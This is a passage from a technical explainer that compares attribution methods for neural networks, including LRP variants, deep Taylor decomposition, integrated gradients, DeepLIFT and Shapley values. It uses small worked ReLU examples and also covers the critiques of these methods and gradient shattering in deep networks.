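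LRP-0 and the positive-only rule give different results one layer further down. The neuron for x₁ + x₂ received 3 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and both rules divide its 2.5 into 1.5 and 1. The neuron for x₁ − x₂ received 3 and −2. The positive-only rule excludes the −2 and assigns all 0.5 to x₁. LRP-0 divides the 0.5 in proportion to 3 and −2, whose sum is 1, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −1.

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Positive-only: x₁, x₂ | LRP-0: x₁, x₂ |
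|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1.5, −1 |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 2.5 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

The positive-only map is (2, 1). The LRP-0 map is (3, 0), the same as gradient×input. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives (2.25, 0.75), and raising γ moves the map steadily from (3, 0) towards (2, 1).

It is hard to say which of these maps is right. The positive-only rule assigns 1 to x₂, but setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 3. In the rule's defense, x₂ did supply part of the largest hidden activation. However, x₂ also reduced the activation of the neuron for x₁ − x₂ by the same amount, which the rule leaves out. Both descriptions of the network are accurate, and both maps add up to 3, so conservation cannot be used to choose between them.

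### Why LRP-0 is gradient×input

The match at (3, 2) is an instance of the equivalence that Ancona and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. They credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and to a 2016 report by Kindermans and others. The proof takes only a few lines for a network without biases.

Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has a relevance equal to its activation times its derivative, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. This holds at the output, where the activation is f and the derivative is 1. In the layer below, LRP-0 gives neuron i the relevance

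Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ

An active ReLU neuron has aⱼ = zⱼ, so these two cancel. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. This leaves aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ. The same step works in every layer down to the inputs, where it gives xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Like LRP-ε, gradient×input conserves the score in a ReLU network without biases. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, and for any function that scales in this way, the products xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ add up to f. If the network has biases, both methods leave the same part of the score with the biases instead of assigning it to the inputs. The two methods can differ with other activation functions, because LRP-ε replaces each neuron's slope with the ratio of its output to its total input. For a tanh neuron, this ratio is the average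 slope between zero and the total input, whereas gradient×input uses the slope at the total input.

The complaint that gradients do not add up to the prediction therefore applies to the plain gradient but not to gradient×input. Since multiplying by the input is enough to fix this, the case for the positive-only rule and its relatives has to rest on how they handle negative contributions.

Samek and colleagues make that case in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks. They interpret gradient×input as comparing the actual input with one in which every value has shrunk almost to zero. This reference is very far from most images. They argue that it gives the prediction too little context and produces "spurious negative relevance scores". In the small network, the −1 that x₂ gets from the neuron for x₁ − x₂ would be an example.

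But negative scores can be meaningful. Ancona and colleagues object that the deep Taylor rules assume an input without negative evidence, which they report was not the case in their own tasks. For example, the function f = x₁ − x₂ returns 0 at (5, 5). Gradient×input gives (5, −5), showing two strong influences that cancel. Deep Taylor decomposition requires scores to be non-negative and add up to the output, so its map must be (0, 0). A doctor given a prediction of zero might well want to know whether the network found no evidence or strong evidence on both sides.

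Researchers are still looking for better ways to treat positive and negative contributions. *Hidden Monotonicity (2026)* splits a network into a positive and a negative stream whose difference reproduces the original network, and runs LRP-ε through both at once.

### A reference point for every neuron

Bach and colleagues proposed their rules largely because they seemed sensible. The deep Taylor paper tries to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a reference point x̃:

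f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If f(x̃) = 0, the reference is a root of the function, and the terms of the sum divide the whole score among the inputs, apart from approximation error. For a network that detects buildings, a good root would be the same photograph with only the building blurred. The two images then differ only where the building stands, so only those pixels receive relevance.

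Such a root is hard to find for a deep network because the search is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues also warn that the search can end at an image that looks identical to the original, which would make the map uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by giving each neuron its own small expansion and root.

The derivation begins with a network that has one hidden layer and adds up the hidden activations to get its output. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so their sum is zero only when all of them are zero, and this is the only possible root. Expanding there gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation:

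Rⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

The next step is to find a root of this function. When the inputs cannot be negative, the deep Taylor paper shrinks all inputs with positive weights by the same proportion, and leaves the others alone, until the neuron's total reaches zero. A zero or negative bias guarantees that it will. This gives the positive-only rule, in which the inputs that shrank share the relevance in proportion to their contributions. The others get none, because they have the same value at the root as in the actual input.

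In the small network, the neuron for x₁ − x₂ switches off when x₁ shrinks from 3 to 2, so its root is (2, 2). Only x₁ changes, so it receives all the relevance. The neuron for x₁ + x₂ switches off only when both inputs shrink to zero, so its root is (0, 0) and both inputs receive a share. LRP-0 amounts to using (0, 0) for both neurons, although (0, 0) is not always a valid root. The remaining rules come from other ways of searching for a root. If the inputs can take any value, using the nearest root gives the rule with squared weights, and if they have a fixed range, searching within that range gives the pixel rule.

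Deep Taylor decomposition thus turns the choice of a rule into a choice of what to compare each neuron's input with, which is easier to think about. It also shows that, oddly, the finished map is not based on any single alternative input. The method compares x₂ = 2 with 2 at one neuron and with 0 at another, and the map (2, 1) adds up the results of both comparisons.

Deeper networks require an approximation because the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on the layers above it as well as on its own activation. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ represents the influence of the higher layers. If cₖ were positive and constant, the relevance would again be a ReLU function with rescaled weights, and the same derivation would apply to the next layer down. They argue that cₖ is nearly constant because any one activation affects it only indirectly, through two nested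 sums.

The deep Taylor paper tests the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A network had to output 100 if the picture contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and 0 if it contained no digit from 0 to 3. Squared gradients put a considerable part of their weight on the border of the picture, where there was no information. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large fraction of the score. The deep Taylor scores added up to the full output, but the rules guarantee this, so it is little evidence that the relevance landed on the right pixels. The maps covered the digit completely but were somewhat blurred.

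### Does the derivation hold?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory does not justify LRP's rules. A ReLU network is linear only within regions of inputs where its gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same region as the input, because the gradient elsewhere may be completely different. In deep networks these regions can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding the network layer by layer does not enlarge the area in which a root may lie.

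Sixt and Landgraf then consider the case where all the roots lie in the right region. If the roots stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root, plus a term for the relevance at the root itself. This is gradient×input with a different reference. If the roots move with the input, there is another term, which depends on how they move. The positive-only rule is an example of this second case, since the root of the neuron for x₁ − x₂ is always (x₂, x₂), which changes whenever x₂ does. Because the theory puts few limits on the choice of roots, they conclude that this extra term could be used to justify any map.

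Sixt and Landgraf also object to treating cₖ as a constant. It can be constant only within one linear region, and the method does not ensure that the roots stay in that region. They computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. All four rules they tried produced some roots with a different gradient, which must therefore lie in a different region. Some roots had the same output as the original input, so the difference between the root and the input could not explain the output. They point out that one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. However, the network had random, untrained weights, so the experiment does not show how misleading the maps of trained networks are.

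The rules can still be defended despite this criticism. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP through conservation alone and stressed that, unlike a Taylor expansion, it needs no second point besides the input. The deep Taylor paper also proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, its rules give non-negative scores that add up to the output. But the criticism undermines the claim that the theory establishes which rule is right for a deep network. This matters because people have used the theory as a reason to trust the maps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, which Samek co-wrote, that calls LRP trustworthy because of its theoretical underpinning.

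Without that support, the user has to choose the rule on other grounds. The 2019 overview that introduced LRP-γ advises users to inspect the properties of the network's layers and to ask the map's reader which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. But an explanation that is easy to understand can still be wrong about the network. The choice therefore needs experimental evidence, including tests of whether the map changes when the later layers are changed. The positive-only rule can fail these tests.

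### Adding up parts of a map

Scores that add up to the prediction can also be grouped. In a colour photograph, the scores of the three colour channels add up to the score of a pixel, and the scores of the pixels in a region add up to the score of that region. Montavon and colleagues describe a study by Lapuschkin and others that added up relevance inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a classifier relied on the object and how much on its surroundings. If 3 points of a score of 10 fall inside the box and 7 outside, the surroundings account for 70% of the score under the chosen rule. Squared derivatives can also be added up by region, but their total measures the steepness of the function rather than its value.

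The best-known discovery made with such maps is that the horse classifier, which had won a competition, relied on a copyright tag. Samek and colleagues compare it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. They note that such errors are very hard to find with standard accuracy measures. A classifier that depends on a tag can score well when the test photographs carry the tag and fail when they don't. A heatmap shows the tag directly, and pooling the relevance over the tag's area would show how much of the horse score came from it.

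This is a strong argument for looking at heatmaps, but a weaker one for preferring LRP to the gradient. A saliency map might have highlighted the tag as well, since altering the tag would presumably have changed the score. Redistribution also shows how much of the score the tag accounts for, but that amount depends on the rule. In the small network, x₂ accounts for a third of the score under the positive-only rule and for none of it under LRP-0. Montavon and colleagues suggest showing the shares as a pie chart when there are few inputs, but a pie chart can't show a negative share, so it suits the positive-only rule better than LRP-0.

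LRP can also follow only the relevance that passes through a chosen neuron, which Montavon and colleagues call filtering. In the small network, the positive-only map (2, 1) is the sum of (0.5, 0) from the neuron for x₁ − x₂ and (1.5, 1) from the neuron for x₁ + x₂. In an image classifier, filtering can separate parts of an explanation that overlap in the full heatmap. Gradient×input can also be separated by neuron, because it is the same calculation as LRP-0 in a ReLU network. In the small network, its signed products split into (1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1). Montavon and colleagues nevertheless list filtering as an advantage of LRP over both gradient×input and squared gradients.

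The usual way of displaying a heatmap hides the total that LRP conserves. Bach and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute score before colouring it, so a photograph with a horse score of 2 can look as red as one with a score of 20. They warn that weak evidence can look prominent in an image that contains none of the classes. Dividing every map by the largest score in the whole set of images avoids this because it preserves the differences in score between maps.

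## The case for attributions that depend only on the function computed

Supporters of LRP choose a propagation rule and then check whether its maps look sensible or pass a test. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) instead started with properties they thought every attribution method should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that has them. They did this because when a map did badly in an experiment, they couldn't tell whether the test images were unnatural, the network was misbehaving or the attribution method was at fault.

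Two of these axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance, matter most for the comparison with LRP. Sensitivity requires that if the input differs from a reference input, or baseline, in only one feature and the outputs also differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that gradients violate sensitivity and that LRP violates implementation invariance, because LRP maps can differ between such networks.

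### Saturation

Their example of a failure of sensitivity has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient×input. This is correct for small changes, but an attribution of zero poorly explains why the output is 1 when it would have been 0 at x = 0. This problem is called saturation, and it can also occur in classifiers. When an input already contains plenty of evidence for a class, the classifier's output may not respond to slightly more or less of it.

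Integrated gradients deals with saturation by looking at the slope along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. It moves in a straight line, averages each partial derivative over the line and multiplies the average by the distance that input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1.

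Integrated gradients is complete relative to its baseline x′, meaning that its scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This is because integrating the gradient along the line from x′ to x gives the total change in f. In practice, programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the total afterwards and using more steps if it is not close to f(x) − f(x′).

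The user still has to choose the baseline. With a baseline of 1, where the example function has already levelled off, x gets an attribution of 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image. Both properties matter because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the map would partly reflect the alteration.

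They also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed equally. A method that depends only on the function can thus expose a mistake in the network's architecture, provided that the mistake affects the function.

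DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje in 2017, is a faster way to use a baseline. It runs the network on the baseline and the actual input, then passes the difference in output backwards in proportion to how much each contribution changed. Ancona and colleagues show that this replaces each neuron's slope with its average slope between the two runs. In the saturation example, the hidden neuron's total falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0, so its average slope is 0.5. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients, but needs only one backward pass.

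The shortcut can fail in networks that multiply signals. Ancona and colleagues use the function max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂), which equals 4 at (3, 2). With a zero baseline, their formulation of DeepLIFT attributes 4 to each input, for a total of 8. Integrated gradients attributes 2.67 to x₁ and 1.33 to x₂, which add up to the function's value of 4.

Only some versions of LRP avoid saturation and satisfy sensitivity, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with the first and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists it as having the second. At x = 2 the hidden neuron is off, so LRP-0 assigns the entire score to the output neuron's bias and none to x. To give x the full score of 1, the rule would have to redistribute the biases' shares to the inputs.

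### Taking inputs away

Leave-one-out measures an input's contribution more directly, by setting that input to its baseline value and recording how far the output falls. For max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2), removing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to 2 and removing x₂ changes nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). These scores add up to only 1, although the output is 3. At (3, 3) both scores are zero, because removing either input leaves the other to keep the output at 3.

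Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders:

| Order | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The scores are (2, 1), and they are complete because each order accounts for the whole change from 0 to 3. At (3, 3), each input gets a score of 1.5.

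The main drawback is the amount of computation, since n inputs can be added in n! orders. Programs sample only some of these orders, but even one order for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of those runs use partly filled-in images unlike anything in the training data. It is also unclear what "absent" should mean. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish between drawing a missing feature's value from a reference distribution, regardless of the other features, and using values that are plausible given the others. The two methods agree only if the features are independent. For example, filling in a loan applicant's age without regard to experience may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

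Integrated gradients and Shapley values are related because both follow paths from the baseline to the input. Adding x₁ and then x₂ follows a path from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 2), while integrated gradients takes the diagonal. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics, where the same mathematics is used to divide a project's cost among its users. According to the theorem, methods that add up gradients along a path are the only ones that are complete and implementation invariant, give zero to inputs with no effect, and preserve weighted sums of functions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But averages over several paths can also do this, and Shapley values are such an average.

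More than one attribution method satisfies the axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

### One function, several networks

Implementation invariance is the more serious charge against LRP. The network used so far for max(x₁, x₂) has three hidden neurons, and at (3, 2) the positive-only rule gives (2, 1). For non-negative inputs, a network with two hidden neurons computes the same function:

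f = max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At (3, 2) the hidden activations are 2 and 1. The 2 comes entirely from x₂. The positive-only rule assigns the 1 entirely to x₁, because x₂ lowered that neuron's total. The map is now (1, 2), so x₂ has become the more important input, although both networks give the same output for every input. Swapping x₁ and x₂ gives a third network, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁), for which the rule returns (3, 0).

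The two-neuron network starts with x₂ and adds any excess of x₁ over x₂, and its positive-only map matches the Shapley order in which x₂ comes first. The map for the mirror-image network matches the order in which x₁ comes first. The three-neuron network treats the inputs alike, and its map gives the average of the other two, which here equals the Shapley values. So the network's design or training in effect determines the order, and a reader cannot tell from the map which order was used.

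The positive-only rule can even give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) warns that an equivalent network could be built that carries relevance into parts of an image disconnected from the output. For example, for non-negative inputs, max(0, x₁ + x₃) − max(0, x₃) equals x₁, so x₃ has no effect. At x₁ = 3 and x₃ = 6, the output is 9 − 6 = 3. The rule ignores the −6, sends all the relevance to the neuron that computed 9, and divides it between x₁ and x₃ in the ratio 3 to 6, so x₃ receives 2 of the 3 units of relevance.

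LRP-0 avoids this problem in these networks. It gives (3, 0) for all three versions of max(x₁, x₂) and assigns nothing to x₃, because it equals gradient×input in a ReLU network. Equivalent networks have the same gradients because, by the chain rule, multiplying slopes through the hidden layers gives the slope of the whole function. DeepLIFT uses average slopes, which do not generally combine this way when several inputs meet at a neuron, so it is not implementation invariant either.

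The example that Sundararajan and colleagues give against both methods has biases:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, and both return 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. An LRP rule that divides all of a neuron's relevance among its inputs, and assigns none to the bias, gives the same two maps. But if the biases keep their shares, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both networks, and the remaining −1 stays with the bias. The claim that LRP violates implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats, is therefore too broad. It applies to the positive-only rule and its relatives, and to versions that redistribute the biases' shares. However, people who use LRP on images mostly rely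 on such rules.

### Comparing the answers

The table lists the scores for max(x₁, x₂) at (3, 2), with a baseline of zero for methods that need one. It also shows whether the scores change smoothly where x₁ and x₂ become equal.

| Method | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Sum | Same for all three networks | Smooth at x₁ = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gradient×input | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
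| Integrated gradients | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| LRP-0 | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Positive-only, three-neuron network | (2, 1) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Positive-only, two-neuron network | (1, 2) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Integrated gradients agrees with gradient×input here because x₁ is the larger input along the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), so the gradient is constant. The two methods also agree in any ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero. They can differ with another baseline. From (0, 1), x₂ is the larger input for the first half of the line, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, 0.5), which adds up to the output's rise from 1 to 3.

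The methods disagree mainly about an input that is present but does not determine the result. Suppose a seller receives bids of $3 million and $2 million and accepts the higher one. The winner pays the whole price, which gives the attribution (3, 0). Without the winner, the seller would have got $2 million, so the winner's presence added only $1 million, which gives (1, 0). The losing bid would have mattered if the winner had not bid, and (2, 1) gives credit for that. Each of these attributions answers a different, sensible question about the bids. It is harder to find such a question for (1, 2), except one that assumes the lower bid arrived first.

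Shapley values are the only attributions in the table that add up to the score, change smoothly with the input, and do not depend on how the network is wired. The last two properties hold for any continuous network with a fixed baseline, because Shapley values are computed only from the network's outputs. But the three properties together don't guarantee a good explanation, since splitting the score equally among the inputs also satisfies them. An additional axiom, that an input with no effect on the function gets zero, rules out the equal split.

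Smoothness also has a drawback. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others that a continuous attribution method can fail to show people what to change near a decision boundary, where the right change switches abruptly. To raise max(x₁, x₂) by a small step, one should increase x₁ at (3, 2.99) and x₂ at (3, 3.01). The gradient jumps between these two points and identifies the right input at each, while the Shapley values stay close to (1.5, 1.5) at both.

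### The reply from LRP's side

Researchers who work on LRP concede that its maps depend on the network's structure. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, cite a demonstration by Montavon in which two implementations of the same function received very different relevance scores. They explain that LRP models a prediction as messages passing through the network, so the network's structure affects the explanation "by design".

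This position is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer. Two pupils can get the same sum right by different methods, and accounts of their working should differ. The wiring also matters to a developer who plans to modify the network. For example, deleting the neuron for x₁ − x₂ lowers the output at the input (3, 2) from 3 to 2 in the two-neuron network, but only to 2.5 in the three-neuron one.

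Attributions that depend on a network's implementation are harder to defend to people who want to know how the classifier will treat them. Equivalent networks return the same output for every input, so a difference between their maps can't help anyone predict a decision. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* justifies the implementation invariance axiom on the grounds that, without it, the scores may carry information about the architecture rather than the function. A heatmap over pixels is also an odd way to describe a network's internal structure, since it leaves out the hidden neurons, where the difference lies.

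It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function. The most familiar ways for this to happen do not affect the positive-only rule. Reordering the neurons of a layer leaves the map unchanged, and so does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, because every contribution keeps its proportion. Separate training runs also usually end at different functions. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* gives a computer-checked proof that when models perform equally well but rank correlated features differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across them and complete. Implementation invariance does not prevent that kind of instability.

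Equivalent networks do arise routinely from batch normalisation, a layer that standardises each neuron's total during training. Once training is over, it only applies a fixed scale s, mean μ and offset c to a total z:

BN(z) = s(z − μ) + c

Suppose a neuron computes z = x₁ − x₂, which is 1 at (3, 2), and the normalisation multiplies this by −1 and adds 3, giving 2. If the positive-only rule treats the normalisation as a separate layer, the only contribution there is −1, so there is no positive contribution to divide the relevance by. But a program can merge the two steps into one layer with weights −1 and 1 and a bias of 3. The rule then gives the full 2 to x₂.

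Pahde and colleagues propose merging normalisation layers into neighbouring layers before applying LRP, so that networks which differ only in such details are explained in the same standard form. If a layer with weights w and bias b is followed by a normalisation that maps z to s(z − μ) + c, the merged layer has weights sw and bias s(b − μ) + c. If a ReLU stands between the normalisation and the next layer, as in the DenseNet image classifiers, they first swap the normalisation and the ReLU by giving the ReLU a new threshold. Merging is still a problem where the normalisation comes directly before a convolution that pads the borders of the image, because the merged bias would have to vary with position. They report that merging generally improved explanations for every architecture they tested, though by different amounts on different measures. Zennit, a software package for LRP, includes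 tools for merging these layers.

Merging solves a practical problem but does not remove the objection. Pahde and colleagues define the standard form as one shared by all models that implement the same function, but their procedure only removes certain layers. The two-neuron and three-neuron networks for max(x₁, x₂) contain no batch normalisation, so the procedure leaves both unchanged. The positive-only rule still gives (1, 2) for one and (2, 1) for the other.

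### Does adding up make an explanation good?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network is wired. They are also complete, meaning that their attributions account for the whole score. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply to these methods because they are both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if it scores each input separately when the function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

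They assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. They also assume that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it.

The proof starts with a model that depends on only one feature. Linearity and completeness then require that feature's score to equal the model's output at x minus its average output over the baseline. The model can rise, fall or stay flat near x, and its outputs further away can be chosen to give this difference any value. Every score is therefore compatible with every local behaviour, so inferring the model's behaviour near x from the score alone is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

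This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time, for suitable baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores could show which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test is harsh because it uses single pixels, which rarely have much influence on a classifier.

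The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not complete, can always detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

LRP mostly falls outside the theorem as well, though for reasons that do little to recommend it. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as something that takes a function, a baseline and an input. The positive-only rule also needs the network's wiring, and it is not linear in their sense, since it can give x₃ a score of 2 when the function is x₁. LRP-0 falls outside because its input scores are not complete in a ReLU network with biases, and ReLU networks without biases are too restricted to satisfy the theorem's second assumption. LRP-0 equals gradient×input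 in ReLU networks, so a user who knows the value of a nonzero input can divide its score by that value to recover the slope.

The positive-only rule still has the weakness that the theorem exposes. At (3, 2), the three-neuron network for max(x₁, x₂) gets the map (2, 1), although a small increase in x₂ has no effect on its output. The linear function ⅔x₁ + ½x₂ also returns 3 at (3, 2) and gets the same map, but its output rises by half of any increase in x₂. Conservation holds in both cases, but the map does not show this difference.

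So completeness cannot support the claim that a map reveals how the network behaves. It ensures that the attributions add up to the right total, but not that each input receives the right share. This is useful when the total itself matters, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer may reasonably ask for an itemised bill. The customer would still need to know which baseline the insurer used, because the items add up only to the difference between the customer's premium and the baseline's.

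## Do the noise and jumps in gradient maps come from the network or from the method?

LRP might still have the advantage of steadier maps, even if adding up to the score does not make a map informative. Gradient maps can change abruptly between two similar inputs, and a single map of a photograph often looks speckled. A steadier map leaves out real information about the network if the network itself behaves this erratically, but not if the erratic behaviour comes only from the way the map is calculated.

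The network with three hidden neurons for max(x₁, x₂) shows how a jump arises. Moving from (2.6, 2.4) to (2.4, 2.6) leaves the output at 2.6, but gradient×input changes from (2.6, 0) to (0, 2.6). The positive-only map changes only from (1.4, 1.2) to (1.2, 1.4). Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest value that the following ratio takes for any two inputs x and x′:

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

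The numerator is the sum of the absolute score changes, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs. Here gradient×input changes by 5.2 over a distance of 0.28, a ratio of about 18, while the positive-only map changes by 0.4, a ratio of 1.4. Between the closer points (2.501, 2.499) and (2.499, 2.501), the ratio for gradient×input rises to about 1,770, while the ratio for the positive-only map stays at 1.4, its maximum for this network.

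The jump in gradient×input comes from a neuron that is about to switch off. At (2.6, 2.4), the neuron for x₁ − x₂ has a relevance of only 0.1. LRP-0, which equals gradient×input here, splits this in proportion to 2.6 and −2.4, so x₁ gets 1.3 and x₂ gets −1.2. When the inputs cross the diagonal, these large shares vanish and the neuron for x₂ − x₁ produces large shares with the opposite signs. The positive-only rule gives the whole 0.1 to x₁, so little changes when the neuron switches off.

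The plain gradient also jumps at the diagonal, but correctly, because the slope of the output changes there. Gradient×input turns this change of slope into a transfer of the entire score between inputs, even though the score itself does not jump.

A steady map can still be misleading. In the two-hidden-neuron network for the same function, the positive-only map also changes gradually, but at the input (2.6, 2.4) it is (0.2, 2.4), which gives nearly all the credit to the smaller input.

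### A digit moved across the image

Montavon and colleagues looked for the same effect in a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They moved a "2" from left to right across the image, added up the scores in each quarter of the map, and followed the four totals. The network's output varied relatively little, but the totals varied strongly for squared gradients and for gradient×input, which they call simple Taylor decomposition. Only the deep Taylor version of LRP, which uses the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, gave reasonably continuous curves.

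Some change is correct in this test, because the evidence moves from the left half of the image to the right. But adding up the scores in each quarter averages out much of the speckle between neighbouring pixels, so the remaining swings are shifts of importance between large regions. A user could easily misread these shifts. The demonstration covers one digit and one network, so it doesn't show how large the swings usually are.

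LRP can be discontinuous too. Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in each small block and discard the others. Bach and colleagues originally passed all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, so the map jumps whenever a different neuron becomes the largest. Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing the relevance in proportion to the activations instead. Neurons with activations of 5 and 4.9 then receive 50.5% and 49.5% of the relevance, and a small change in either activation barely alters the map. However, the neuron with 4.9 gets almost half the relevance even though its value never reached the next layer.

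### Shattered gradients

Deep networks contain many more neurons that can switch on or off, so their gradients can jump at many more points. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how much structure remains in these gradients. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2.

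With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk. Moving along the line switches neurons on one at a time, and each switch adds one weight to the slope, so neighbouring points have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues treat the gradient as a sum over all the paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron along it is on, and nothing otherwise. They assume that each input switches on half the neurons in a layer and that any two inputs have a quarter of the neurons on in common, so half the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. After L layers, the two inputs share a fraction 1/2ᴸ of their active paths. The paths they don't share have unrelated random weights, so the correlation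 between the two gradients is also 1/2ᴸ. With ten layers, it is about 0.001.

Residual networks lose this order much more slowly. They add the input of each block of layers to its output, so signals can bypass the block. With batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L instead of 1/2ᴸ. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1, depending on a constant that scales what each block adds. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. When they gave convolutional networks 256 small colour photographs, the similarities between the photographs' gradients quickly disappeared with depth in the plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in the residual ones.

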